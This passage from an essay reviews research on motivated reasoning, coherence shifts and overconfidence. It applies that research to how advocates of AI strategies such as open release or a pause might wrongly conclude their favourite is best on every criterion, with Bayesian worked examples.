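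In one experiment that DeKay describes, both apartments had the same "tasteful, newly renovated interiors", but people still evaluated the identical descriptions in a way that favoured the apartment they already liked. People also distort information against trailing options. When participants chose among six restaurants, they were too generous to the leader, about fair to the one in second place, and increasingly harsh towards those further down. Someone who judged six AI strategies this way would be most unfair to the ones she liked least, so she might never notice that one of them was best on a particular criterion.

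Researchers in these experiments repeatedly interrupt participants to ask which option is ahead, but the questions probably aren't responsible for the distortion. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* reports a test with 223 people, in which dropping the intermediate questions made no significant difference to final choices.

Reading both sides doesn't prevent the problem either. In the three studies in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, people chose what information to look at. Before choosing an option, they showed no tendency to seek out information that supported their preference, and they said they had aimed for a balance of positive and negative facts, but they were still biased when they evaluated what they found. The students in the eye-tracking study by Ban, Mahmud and Osman did spend longer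 on arguments for their own side, but they already had a position on genetically modified food. So an advocate's balanced reading list is weak evidence that she weighed its contents fairly.

### How the last drawback disappears

People easily read neutral information in an option's favour. But most strategies also have real drawbacks, and to judge one best on every criterion, a person has to stop counting its drawbacks against it. In 1983 the psychologist Henry Montgomery proposed that people do this in order to reach a decision. They find a promising option and check whether it is worse than its rivals in any respect. If it is, they might decide that the drawback hardly matters, dwell on an advantage, or treat the two as cancelling out. They are looking for what Montgomery called a dominance structure, a view of the options in which nothing counts against the favourite, so that they can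 commit to it without having to make trade-offs.

The experimental evidence for such theories was fairly limited when Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested whether people change their minds about what they value while choosing. They asked 80 students to imagine looking for a job in marketing. Before the students heard about any particular job, they rated how desirable various features would be and how much each kind of feature mattered. Later they received two offers:

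| | Splendor | Bonnie's Best |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Office | Private | Cubicle |
| Salary | $600 below the industry average | $800 above it |
| Holiday | Minimal | Generous |

Each offer was better in two respects and worse in two. The researchers then added a fifth feature, location, to favour one offer. They told half the students that Splendor was in a lively part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull one, and told the other half the reverse. Most students chose the offer with the better location, 92% when it was Splendor and 72% when it was Bonnie's Best.

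Choosing a job for its location is reasonable, but the students also changed their ratings of the other four features, which have nothing to do with restaurants and shops. They rated the features of the job they chose higher as a group than they had beforehand, and those of the job they rejected lower. Students who chose different jobs also diverged in the same way on how much the commute, the office and the holidays mattered, but not on how much salary mattered. Simon and colleagues call these changes coherence shifts.

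The ratings also became more closely related. Simon and colleagues measured this with a statistic that is near 0 when ratings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. It rose from −0.22 before the students saw the offers to 0.48 afterwards. Correlated criteria make it more likely that one option really is best on all of them, so an advocate who claims this might defend it by saying that her criteria are related. The job experiment shows that her decision could have created some of that correlation.

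In a second experiment with 80 more students, there was no difference in location, and the students had to postpone their decision because one company might be about to close its vacancies. Simon and colleagues scored the ratings so that negative numbers favoured Bonnie's Best. Among students who chose it, the average rating moved from −0.07 to −0.22 while they were still waiting, and to −0.27 after they chose. This supports the idea that the shift helps people decide and doesn't just make them feel better about a decision afterwards. However, the result was one-sided, because the ratings of those who chose Splendor went from 0.06 to 0.07 and then 0.11, which could easily be chance.

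Nobody in these experiments came to prefer a lower salary to a higher one. Simon and colleagues had found larger shifts in their earlier work on legal cases, and they think this was partly because legal arguments are more abstract and ambiguous. Arguments about how a pause in AI development would affect the concentration of power are probably more like the legal arguments than the salaries. But even fairly concrete judgements can shift. In the five experiments of *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, people who had to choose between two snacks changed their ratings of both pleasure and nutrition to favour the snack they chose, and changed them more when the choice was difficult.

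In a few experiments, people have produced the kind of false dominance Montgomery described. DeKay and colleagues asked participants to imagine receiving a warning that a dam might fail and to decide how to respond. The right response normally depends on how likely the dam is to fail, since evacuating is better if it fails and staying is better if it holds. Some participants distorted their evaluations of the possible outcomes so much that one response came out better whether or not the dam failed, so by their own ratings the probability of failure no longer mattered.

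The same is true of an AI strategist who concludes that her plan is best whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. She might be right, but she should worry that her conclusion no longer depends on how dangerous AI is.

### Low risk and high benefit

Researchers have studied how people judge risk and benefit, which bears on two of the criteria for AI strategies, risk and benefits forgone. Among technologies in use, higher risk should, if anything, go with higher benefit, because people tend to abandon technologies that are both dangerous and useless. But people asked to rate technologies usually say that the riskier ones are less beneficial.

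Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues suggested in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that people use their general feeling about a technology to judge both its risks and its benefits. In their first study, 54 Australian students rated 23 items such as cars, pesticides and air travel. Half of the students had about five seconds for each rating, which left little time to think. For a typical item, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among those who took their time.

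In the second study, students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and then rated them again. One group read that nuclear power had a good safety record. On a ten-point scale, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits, which the text had not mentioned, rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

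Many individual cases did not fit these averages. The texts moved their target rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as Finucane and colleagues predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31%, and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Two decades later, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, having registered their plans in advance. Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect on the rating they didn't mention:

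| What people read | Rating it did not mention | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

People who read that a technology had few benefits lowered their opinion of its benefits but didn't think it any riskier. Efendic and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that news about low benefits doesn't stir much feeling and that people realise useless technologies are seldom dangerous. They point out that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings cause the link between judgements of risk and benefit. People might, for instance, take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

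The replication makes the effect hard to dismiss, whatever its cause. It suggests that when Marta reads a reassuring study of how criminals use open models, she may also raise her estimate of the models' value to the economy, even though the study contains no evidence about that. Someone who reads an alarming study may decide that a pause would do less harm than he used to think.

### Morally right and therefore effective

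Some people support an AI strategy mainly because they think it is morally right. They may believe that no private company has the right to risk everyone's lives, or that no small group should control such a powerful technology. Neither belief implies anything about whether a pause would be easy to enforce or whether open models help criminals. But in other debates, people's moral views affect their beliefs about practical results.

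In May 2015, Nebraska's legislators overrode their governor's veto and abolished the death penalty. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, quote an advocate of abolition who said of capital punishment, "It's not pro-life, it's not limited government, and doesn't deter crime". The governor, Pete Ricketts, said capital punishment was consistent with both Catholic teaching and public safety. Each side thought that both the moral and the practical arguments supported its position. A person could just as well have said that executions are wrong but prevent some murders, or that murderers deserve to die but executing them deters nobody.

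Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, looked for the same pattern in a larger group. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, in one study they asked 1,567 visitors to a moral psychology website about capital punishment, harsh interrogation, embryonic stem cell research and teaching school pupils about condoms. Participants first judged how moral each practice was regardless of its results, and then estimated its harms and benefits. On all four topics, the more immoral people thought a practice was, the more harm and the less benefit they expected from it.

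People's moral judgements matched their factual ones even in an imaginary case. In the footbridge dilemma, a bystander can save several people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man into its path. People who thought it inherently wrong to push him also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley, and that he would suffer more, than other people did.

These people might instead have thought capital punishment wrong because they believed it didn't work. To test this, Liu and Ditto asked people about capital punishment before and after they read an essay for or against it. The essays argued only about whether executions are right in themselves and left out deterrence, wrongful convictions and every other consequence. Readers of the essay against became more convinced that the death penalty was immoral, and more likely to think that it killed innocent people and failed to prevent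 crime. The essay in favour had the opposite effect on both sets of beliefs.

This is good evidence that moral views can change factual ones, though some of the change may have been sensible. A reader who meets a persuasive opponent of the death penalty might infer that thoughtful people tend to oppose it and that they probably have practical reasons too.

In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto later proposed a longer sequence, in which people first come to see an issue as a moral one, then construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral verdict, and socialisation reinforces the result. If so, an AI strategist might pick up a complete set of factual beliefs from colleagues who share her values, without constructing any of them herself.

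### Wanting consistency without wanting a conclusion

People can slant evidence even when they have nothing to gain. The people Ziva Kunda studied did want a particular answer, for example that their coffee was harmless. But Simon's students were never going to work at Splendor, and most people who compare imaginary brands in a laboratory can't care much which one wins. Mock jurors have no stake either, yet according to the American Psychological Association, Kurt Carlson and J. Edward Russo found that both students and prospective jurors evaluated new trial evidence in favour of whichever party they currently preferred.

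Russo traces information distortion to a desire for consistency, which leads people to interpret new facts as agreeing with what they already think. Someone who wants consistency has no reason to care which option is ahead, so her bias should switch when her preference does. This seems to have happened in the legal case that Simon, Snow and Read (2004) used in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, where participants who changed their preferred verdict also changed their view of the facts to match. The shifts were similar in people with different attitudes. A company's lobbyist, by contrast, would keep defending the company's position whatever the latest evidence suggested.

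In one study that Russo describes, paying people to be accurate made distortion worse, even when the researchers paid for accurate evaluations of each piece of information as well as for a good final decision. This seems to have happened because the prospect of money put participants in a good mood, which increases distortion. The result suggests that not caring enough about the truth isn't the only problem. People also can't tell how much they distort information. When researchers explained the bias and asked participants to estimate how much it had affected the decision they had just made, the estimates had essentially no correlation with the actual effect.

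Professionals distort information too, although *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* reports that auditors do it less than salespeople. A person's job can also create the initial leaning. In an experiment DeKay describes, Engel and Glöckner assigned participants to the prosecution or the defence before they read a criminal case. Participants were then offered a reward for correctly predicting the verdict, but their role still affected their predictions because they had interpreted the evidence to suit it.

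So a false clean sweep can arise without self-interest. Two graduate students with no ties to any company or campaign might start with different reports, one on criminals using AI to write malware and the other on a few firms controlling the world's computing power. If order affects them as it affects people choosing apartments, they could read the same books over the following year and finish with clean sweeps for opposite strategies. Neither wanted a particular strategy to win at first, so this doesn't start as motivated convergence, but it may become so once they have published their conclusions and want to be right.

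Marta's colleague therefore can't rule out bias by showing that Marta has no shares in the company and would happily work elsewhere. Marta might have read about the benefits of outside scrutiny first and let that shape her other judgements.

Russo reports that decision-making groups show no information distortion while their members favour different options, because they argue about what each fact means. Once all members favour the same option, distortion rises well above the level found in individuals. An organisation whose staff all support one AI strategy may therefore be more likely to wrongly conclude that it is best on every criterion than any of them would be alone.

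## Whether expertise protects against this bias

Researchers have found that intelligence, numerical skill and professional experience mostly don't stop people from favouring their own side. However, the popular claim that clever people are even more biased than everyone else has done poorly in later tests. Marta's colleague might worry less if he learned that she had a doctorate, had worked on AI policy for ten years and cared more about preventing a catastrophe than about her career, but these facts wouldn't rule out bias.

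### Intelligence

The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak found that myside bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one study, people wrote arguments for and against proposals such as allowing the sale of organs. They tended to give more arguments for their own position, and the size of this imbalance was unrelated to their cognitive ability.

Stanovich and West also looked at beliefs that suit people's habits or politics. Smokers, for example, were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is bad for health, and people who voted for George W. Bush were more likely than John Kerry's voters to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorism. Participants showed this kind of bias on 15 issues, and those with higher cognitive ability did not show less of it on any of them.

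In another experiment, some participants read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. Of these participants, 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. Some of this 27-point gap may be reasonable, since Americans might hesitate to tell Germany what to do. But participants of above-average intelligence were just as likely to show the bias as the rest.

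Most of these participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the general public, which makes any link with intelligence harder to detect. Intelligence also helps when people know they should set their beliefs aside. In one test of belief bias, participants must assume that everything people smoke is good for them and work out whether it follows that cigarettes are. More intelligent participants do better at this. They seem able to separate what they believe from what follows logically, but often don't unless someone asks them to, and nobody asks Marta to when she writes about open models.

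### Whether clever people rationalise better

Intelligence may even make the bias worse, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that used tables like the one below. The numbers in this one are invented.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used a new skin cream | 200 | 100 |
| Did not use it | 80 | 20 |

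The table suggests that the cream does harm, because only 67% of the people who used it got better, compared with 80% of those who didn't. Someone in a hurry might notice only that 200 is more than 100 or 80, and conclude that the cream works.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of this kind. Some participants read that it came from a skin cream trial, and others that it compared crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers switched the column headings for half of each group, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban reduced crime and sometimes that it increased crime.

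Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. Among those in roughly the top tenth for numeracy (skill at reasoning with numbers), 75% got the skin cream version right, but only 57% got the gun version right. Politics explained the difference. Kahan and colleagues estimated that people with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. For people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points.

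They attribute this to people using their skill selectively. Everyone accepts the quick answer when it is welcome, but when it is unwelcome, numerate people check the figures and discover that it is wrong, which less numerate people can't do. Similarly, if Marta read a study suggesting that open models help criminals, she might examine its methods until she found a flaw, but she might miss the same flaw in a study with a reassuring result.

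The estimate was imprecise, however. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, plus or minus 16. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite one independent team that reproduced the result in Australia, six studies that failed to and three with mixed results. In one of the failed attempts, *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020), participants did better when the correct answer agreed with their politics, but this advantage was no larger among the more numerate.

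Kahan and a co-author objected that failed replications might have used small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original researchers had agreed that it was representative enough. They used the original study's numbers and tested five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. Participants were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numerate people were more accurate by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was if anything larger among less numerate people. It was 19 points for those below the median for numeracy and 2 points for those above it, though this difference could be due to chance.

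These gaps can be converted into the chance of a false clean sweep. Because the correct answer favoured each side about equally often, an unbiased person would give the answer their side prefers half the time. With a gap g between the two accuracy rates,

share of answers that favour one's own side = (1 + g)/2

Take the earlier example of someone who prefers strategy A to an equally good strategy B and has four unrelated criteria left to judge. If she leaned towards A as strongly as the participants leaned towards their own side, the results would be:

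| Estimate of the bias | Gap | Verdicts for A | Chance that A wins all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 points | 50% | 6% |
| Stagnaro and colleagues, all participants | 9.3 points | 55% | 9% |
| Kahan and colleagues, low numeracy | 25 points | 62.5% | 15% |
| Kahan and colleagues, high numeracy | 45 points | 72.5% | 28% |

A bias in reading data tables may not carry over unchanged to judging AI strategies. If it did, the effect of numeracy would depend on which experiment in the table is right. Kahan's figures imply that a numerate strategist would be nearly twice as likely as a less numerate one to conclude wrongly that one strategy is best on every criterion, while Stagnaro's imply that numeracy would make no difference.

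Stagnaro's study is larger and preregistered, and most of the other replications point the same way, so the claim that smarter people rationalise better is now weak. It could still be true of some topics or some kinds of reasoning. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* finds that more knowledgeable people are further apart in their views on immigration, but it allows for explanations other than motivated reasoning.

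Some evidence also suggests that numeracy helps. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate people were more even-handed in judging two made-up studies. The data were too weak to show whether they leaned less towards their own opinion.

So Marta's colleague has no good reason to think that her intelligence makes her more biased. He can expect her to make fewer mistakes than a less able advocate, but her mistakes may be just as likely to favour openness.

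### Aid officials

Most people in these experiments had no professional reason to interpret the data correctly, but civil servants do. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested staff at the World Bank and at the Department for International Development (DfID), which ran Britain's foreign aid. Both organisations require their staff to be impartial. The study invited 4,724 World Bank staff and 1,148 DfID staff, and 43% and 72% responded, for a total of 2,878 participants.

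Banuri and colleagues kept the skin cream but replaced gun control with the minimum wage, a subject on which development staff were more likely to disagree. Some districts of an upper-middle-income country had raised their minimum wage and others hadn't. The table showed the number of districts in which the poorest 40% of people had become richer or poorer four years later. Participants also said, on a ten-point scale, whether incomes should be more equal or larger differences were needed to encourage effort.

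The officials' political views affected how they read the data. Banuri and colleagues call this confirmation bias driven by ideology and describe it as their most striking result. The finding is good evidence that neither expertise nor a duty to be impartial is enough to prevent the bias, at least when people answer a survey alone. In a further experiment, discussion among officials seemed to reduce some of the biases the survey found.

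Dercon (2016), in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, warned that the results don't mean the organisations are biased. An official's first reading of a table normally passes through colleagues and reviewers before it affects a policy. But Banuri and colleagues add that officials are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and burying questionable assumptions in footnotes and appendices. This is their observation about how such organisations work, not something their survey measured. If they are right, experience can teach people how to get a biased conclusion through review.

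### Researchers who analyse the same data

Academic researchers can also judge a study by its conclusion. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes an experiment in which psychologists reviewed a paper about student activists who had occupied a campus building. Each reviewer saw one of two versions that differed only in the result. Left-leaning psychologists rated the paper more highly when it found that the activists had greater well-being than other students. In a later experiment in Norway, researchers rated the same made-up study design more highly when the study's conclusion had left-liberal implications.

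Borjas and Breznau examined whether researchers' political views also affect their results. They used an earlier project in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

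On average, teams that favoured immigration found that it slightly increased support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it found the reverse. The two averages were very close before adjustment, but after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, the gap between them was about as large as the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates.

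They traced about two-thirds of the gap to combinations of five choices, such as whether to count all immigrants living in a country or only each year's net arrivals, and which countries to include. No single choice mattered much. An AI strategist makes similar choices, for instance whether to measure the concentration of power by the number of companies at the frontier or by their shares of computing power. She could defend each choice separately, even if all of them helped her favourite strategy.

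Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They report that the way Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines effectively removed four teams, whose 80 estimates contradicted the hypothesis. This can happen when a team is the only one in its category. The statistical adjustment for that category then absorbs the team's whole result, so the result doesn't contribute to the estimate of ideology's effect. When they changed the coding, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

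The critics also object that the link appears only after adjustment for discipline, and that the original paper doesn't explain why discipline would have hidden it. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they tried 84 versions of the analysis, and ideology made no significant difference in 81. A commenter on the post questioned whether any answer counts as pro-immigration, since some libertarians welcome immigration because they think it weakens support for welfare.

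In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny making a coding error and stand by their conclusions. In the original paper, they tried 883 versions of their own analysis and found an effect in 88% of them, using a looser test of significance. They also acknowledged there that only nine teams opposed immigration and that the project wasn't designed to test for ideological bias.

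The effect is weak evidence that researchers' politics shape their results, because it depends so much on how analysts classify four teams. The experiments with reviewers are more convincing because they randomly assigned the conclusion each reviewer saw. However, the immigration project shows how much freedom analysts have even when someone else has chosen the question and the data, and people who compare AI strategies usually choose both themselves.

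### Overconfidence is a different fault

Experts can also be too sure of their judgements without favouring any side. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 estimates of the chance that a statement was true. For example, they estimated the chance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything.

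Overconfidence is about how sure people are, whereas motivated reasoning is about which answer they lean towards. An analyst who gave every conclusion a 90% chance, whether it helped or hurt her favourite strategy, might be badly overconfident without being motivated. Another might be only 55% sure on each criterion but lean towards the same strategy every time because she wanted it to win.

Overconfidence can still make a weak case that one strategy is best on every criterion look strong. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that strategy A is best on each of five criteria. If her judgements are independent and her confidence is justified, she has a 59% chance of being right about all five. If she is right only 58% of the time on each, as the officials were, the chance is about 7%.

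The officials were also especially inclined to believe false statements. Someone who asks of each criterion "Is open release the best strategy here?" might therefore say yes too often, and might do the same if the question named a pause. Whichever strategy she asked about would then seem best on every criterion, even if she didn't care which won.

The officials answered the survey questions quickly, so the results describe their intuitions. Studies of professional forecasts have had mixed results. Canadian intelligence analysts who made 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East were underconfident, while American assessments of nuclear proliferation began overconfident and improved over time. The overconfidence in the survey also shrank after two minutes of training, so at least part of it is easy to correct. It is unclear from these results whether the same training would reduce motivated reasoning.

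### What might be different about AI strategy

These experiments tested students, the American public, aid officials, academics and people who work in national security, but not AI safety researchers or people who plan AI strategy. Any claim about AI strategists' bias is an inference from these groups, and several features of AI strategy as a field could make the bias stronger or weaker.

The bias may depend partly on how clear the evidence is. In Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, people in Britain read a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. Their answers leaned towards their political views. Explaining the calculation reduced this bias only slightly, but adding percentages that participants could compare directly reduced it substantially. Evidence about AI strategy is rarely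 that clear, so strategists may be more biased than people reading a clear table.

AI strategists also get little feedback. An official can learn the same day that she was wrong about NATO's defence spending, but someone who argues for an AI pause may wait years to see one, and even then can't observe what would have happened without it. So a strategist could repeat the same mistake throughout her career without being forced to notice it.

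The effect of high stakes is harder to predict. Kahan and colleagues argue that an ordinary citizen loses nothing by being wrong about climate change, because one person's opinion hardly affects policy, but may lose friends by disagreeing with them. Some AI strategists advise governments or run research programmes, so their mistakes matter more, which gives them a stronger reason to be accurate. But they may also have salaries, shares or reputations that depend on a particular answer. The national security officials had strong professional reasons to judge uncertainty well but were about as overconfident as members of the public who took the same survey.

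Group loyalty probably matters more in some parts of the field than in others. Kahan and colleagues say that few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans don't divide politically over whether antibiotics work, for example. Whether open models help criminals may have become such a sign among people who campaign for or against open models, while a civil servant new to the subject may not know which answer her friends would expect. Peers can matter even in a profession that prizes independence. Banuri and colleagues cite research on American judges which found that the same judge votes more ideologically when sitting with judges appointed by the same party than on a mixed panel.

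Many people who work on AI safety talk openly about bias, and Lewis's essay on suspicious convergence came from a community that encourages this. This openness could help, because more able people reason better when reminded to set their beliefs aside. But in the experiments that showed this, the reminder came with the problem and told people exactly what to ignore. Having read about motivated reasoning last year is a much weaker reminder, and the participants in Russo's experiments couldn't tell how much they had distorted the evidence even just after hearing the bias explained. If Marta says she knows about these biases and has corrected for them, her colleague should ask what she changed.

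## What a one-sided case tells you about the advocate and about the truth

Suppose Marta can't name anything she changed. Her colleague may then suspect that she wants openness to win, but he still won't know whether openness is the best strategy. Her claim that it wins on every criterion can be strong evidence about her motives but weak evidence about which strategy is best.

In an example with invented figures, Marta's colleague thinks, before she speaks, that there is a 10% chance that openness dominates every rival. The right figure depends on how many rivals there are and how closely the criteria are related. If openness dominates, an honest assessor has a 90% chance of reporting that it does, and a motivated one has a 95% chance. If it doesn't, the honest assessor still has a 10% chance of reporting by mistake that it does, and the motivated one has an 80% chance.

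Openness would dominate in 100 of 1,000 such cases. The honest assessor would report a clean sweep in 90 of those 100 and, wrongly, in 90 of the other 900. Half of her clean-sweep reports would be true, so hearing one should raise the colleague's estimate that openness dominates from 10% to 50%. The motivated assessor would report a clean sweep in 95 of the 100 and, wrongly, in 720 of the 900, so only about 12% of her clean-sweep reports would be true.

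| Who reports the clean sweep | True reports | False reports | Chance that openness dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assessor | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Motivated assessor | 95 | 720 | 12% |
| Equally likely to be either | 92.5 | 405 | 19% |

The colleague can use the same figures to judge Marta. The motivated assessor reports a clean sweep 815 times in 1,000, and the honest one 180 times. If he started out thinking Marta was equally likely to be either, he should now be 82% sure she is motivated. He has learned a good deal about Marta, but his estimate for openness has only risen from 10% to 19%.

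However, he can draw this conclusion about Marta only because he already doubted that openness was dominant. If openness is dominant, honest and motivated assessors will report it almost equally often, so her report is hardly any evidence of bias. People who already support openness will therefore see nothing suspicious in her report.

Bias makes Marta's report weaker evidence, but it doesn't make her claim false. Even if she would report a clean sweep whatever the facts, her colleague should go back to his 10% estimate, not below it. If she ever admits that openness loses on something, that should change his estimate much more than her claim of a clean sweep would. A motivated assessor admits this in only 5 of the 100 cases where openness dominates and in 180 of the 900 where it doesn't, so the admission should lower his estimate from 10% to about 3%.

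### Sound arguments from a biased source

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of its source, without considering the reasons for it. Marta's colleague would commit it if he took the fact that her employer publishes open models as proof that they help criminals. But Lewis argues in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* that ignoring the source is also unwise. He gives the example of a Christian apologist who argues that the evidence favours God's existence. Each of her arguments might be worth considering, but she has probably chosen them to favour her side, so a listener should discount the overall impression they give.

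Suppose there are ten equally good studies of whether open models make software more secure, and five find that they do. Marta shows her colleague three studies, all favourable. If she had picked them at random, the chance that all three would be favourable is 1 in 12, so he might take them as a sign that most of the research is favourable. If she picked them because they were favourable, they show only that at least three such studies exist. He could check all three, find no mistakes and still be misled about the other seven.

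He can also learn from weak arguments. If Marta is clever, well funded and eager to defend openness, she has probably looked hard for good arguments. If her best argument on some criterion is poor, there may not be a better one.

Lewis thinks it is sometimes reasonable to dismiss a biased source without examining its arguments, because it is hard to tell how much to discount them and impartial sources may be available instead. More often, he thinks, Eleanor should keep talking to Oliver, because she may be wrong about his bias, and even a biased opera lover may know things she doesn't.

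### Honest people can reach the same conclusions

An honest assessor with strong prior beliefs can respond to evidence exactly as a motivated one would, so the assumption in the example so far, that the two behave differently, does not always hold.

Suppose two honest people read a study that found open models help criminals. Beforehand, Anna was 90% sure that they don't, and Ben was 90% sure that they do. Both thought there was a 70% chance that the study was reliable, meaning it would give the right answer, and a 30% chance that it was worthless, meaning it was equally likely to give either answer. By Bayes' rule, Anna should now be 61% sure that open models don't help criminals, and should think there is only a 32% chance that the study was reliable. Ben should raise his estimate that it was reliable to 81%.

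Two people can seem to judge the same study by whether they like its conclusion without either doing anything wrong, because a surprising result is a reason to suspect a mistake. *Reasoning about climate change* makes the same point, and warns that a link between people's politics and their judgements isn't evidence of political motivation if it disappears after researchers account for prior beliefs.

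Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the treatments in experiments on bias often change other things that affect reasoning along with political motivation. In the gun-control experiments, for example, a participant who wasn't confident in her arithmetic might sensibly have checked it again when the answer seemed implausible. Ditto et al. (2019), defending their review of research on political bias, reply that they chose the studies least open to this kind of explanation, and that most scientists and laypeople regard those studies as demonstrations of bias.

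A motivated person may also have formed her starting beliefs by wishful thinking and then treated all later evidence correctly. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, take this case from Andrew Little's *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025). They say that almost no experiment could detect it, because she would respond to new facts just as an honest person with the same starting beliefs would. They add that it does less harm in the long run, since enough evidence will eventually bring people with different motives to the same view. In the debate over AI strategy, however, people may have to choose before clear results arrive.

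Nor is it a good sign if everything Marta believes fits together. Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, models a person who chooses the conclusion with the highest value of

log(how likely it is) + how much she wants to believe it

Marta wants particular answers to only a few questions, but those answers affect her beliefs about other questions. Suppose a study finds that open models increased online fraud by 10%. An unbiased reader might conclude that 6 points were real and 4 were error. If Marta wants the real effect to be small and settles on 3, she has to attribute 7 to error. She never cared how good the study was, but she now thinks less of it because that makes a small effect more plausible.

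In the simplest version of Little's model, uncertainty about the answer follows a normal distribution, and

distortion = strength of the wish × variance of the unbiased estimate

In the model, a wish distorts someone's estimate in proportion to the variance of their unbiased estimate, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the distortion from an equally strong wish. If the model is right, even a mild preference could greatly distort someone's view of how a pause would affect the concentration of power, because the evidence is so uncertain.

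Some experiments avoid the problem of prior beliefs. In *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020), a source tells each person that the true answer to a question is higher or lower than her median guess, the figure she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. She therefore thinks truthful and untruthful sources are equally likely to say "higher", so the message gives her no reason to trust or distrust the source. Thaler nonetheless found evidence that people gave more trust to messages that suited their politics, on topics including immigration, crime and climate change. So motivated reasoning does occur, but someone who knows only Marta's conclusion can't tell whether it explains her case. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) likewise argues that when the outputs match, one has to examine the steps that led to them.

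### Lewis's signs of bias

One of the warning signs Lewis describes is a conclusion that survives a change in a major premise. He noticed that people who chose a career before they took up effective altruism often kept it afterwards and found new reasons why it was their best way to do good. Suppose Marta used to favour openness because she thought society would have forty years to adapt to powerful AI. If she now expects five and is just as confident in openness, her colleague should ask why the old reason mattered so little.

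There may be a good answer. She may always have had other, sufficient reasons, or changing course may be costly for her organisation. A new premise can also support an old conclusion directly. One commenter on Lewis's essay pointed out that some animal advocates believe the far future could contain enormous suffering unless the people who shape it care about animals. Caring about the far future therefore gives these advocates a reason to promote concern for animals now.

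One way to investigate motivated reasoning is to ask people what they would conclude if a premise changed, before they know whether it has. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, told some people a fact relevant to a political question and asked what they believed. They asked others what they would believe if the same fact were true. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their views less in response to the real fact than to the hypothetical one, especially when the fact was unfavourable to their side. This fits motivated reasoning, but the first group might also have doubted the fact, which the second group had to assume was true.

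Lewis is also suspicious of supporting reasons that appear only when someone needs them, as Oliver's did when Eleanor mentioned human welfare. But people often don't think about a question until somebody asks it, and many are expected to defend a particular view. In a comment on the essay, the person then running Giving What We Can, which promotes donations to charity, said she was deeply uncertain which cause was best. Conference organisers had nevertheless asked her to argue for prioritising global poverty on a panel, against speakers for other causes. A listener could easily have wrongly concluded that she was rationalising.

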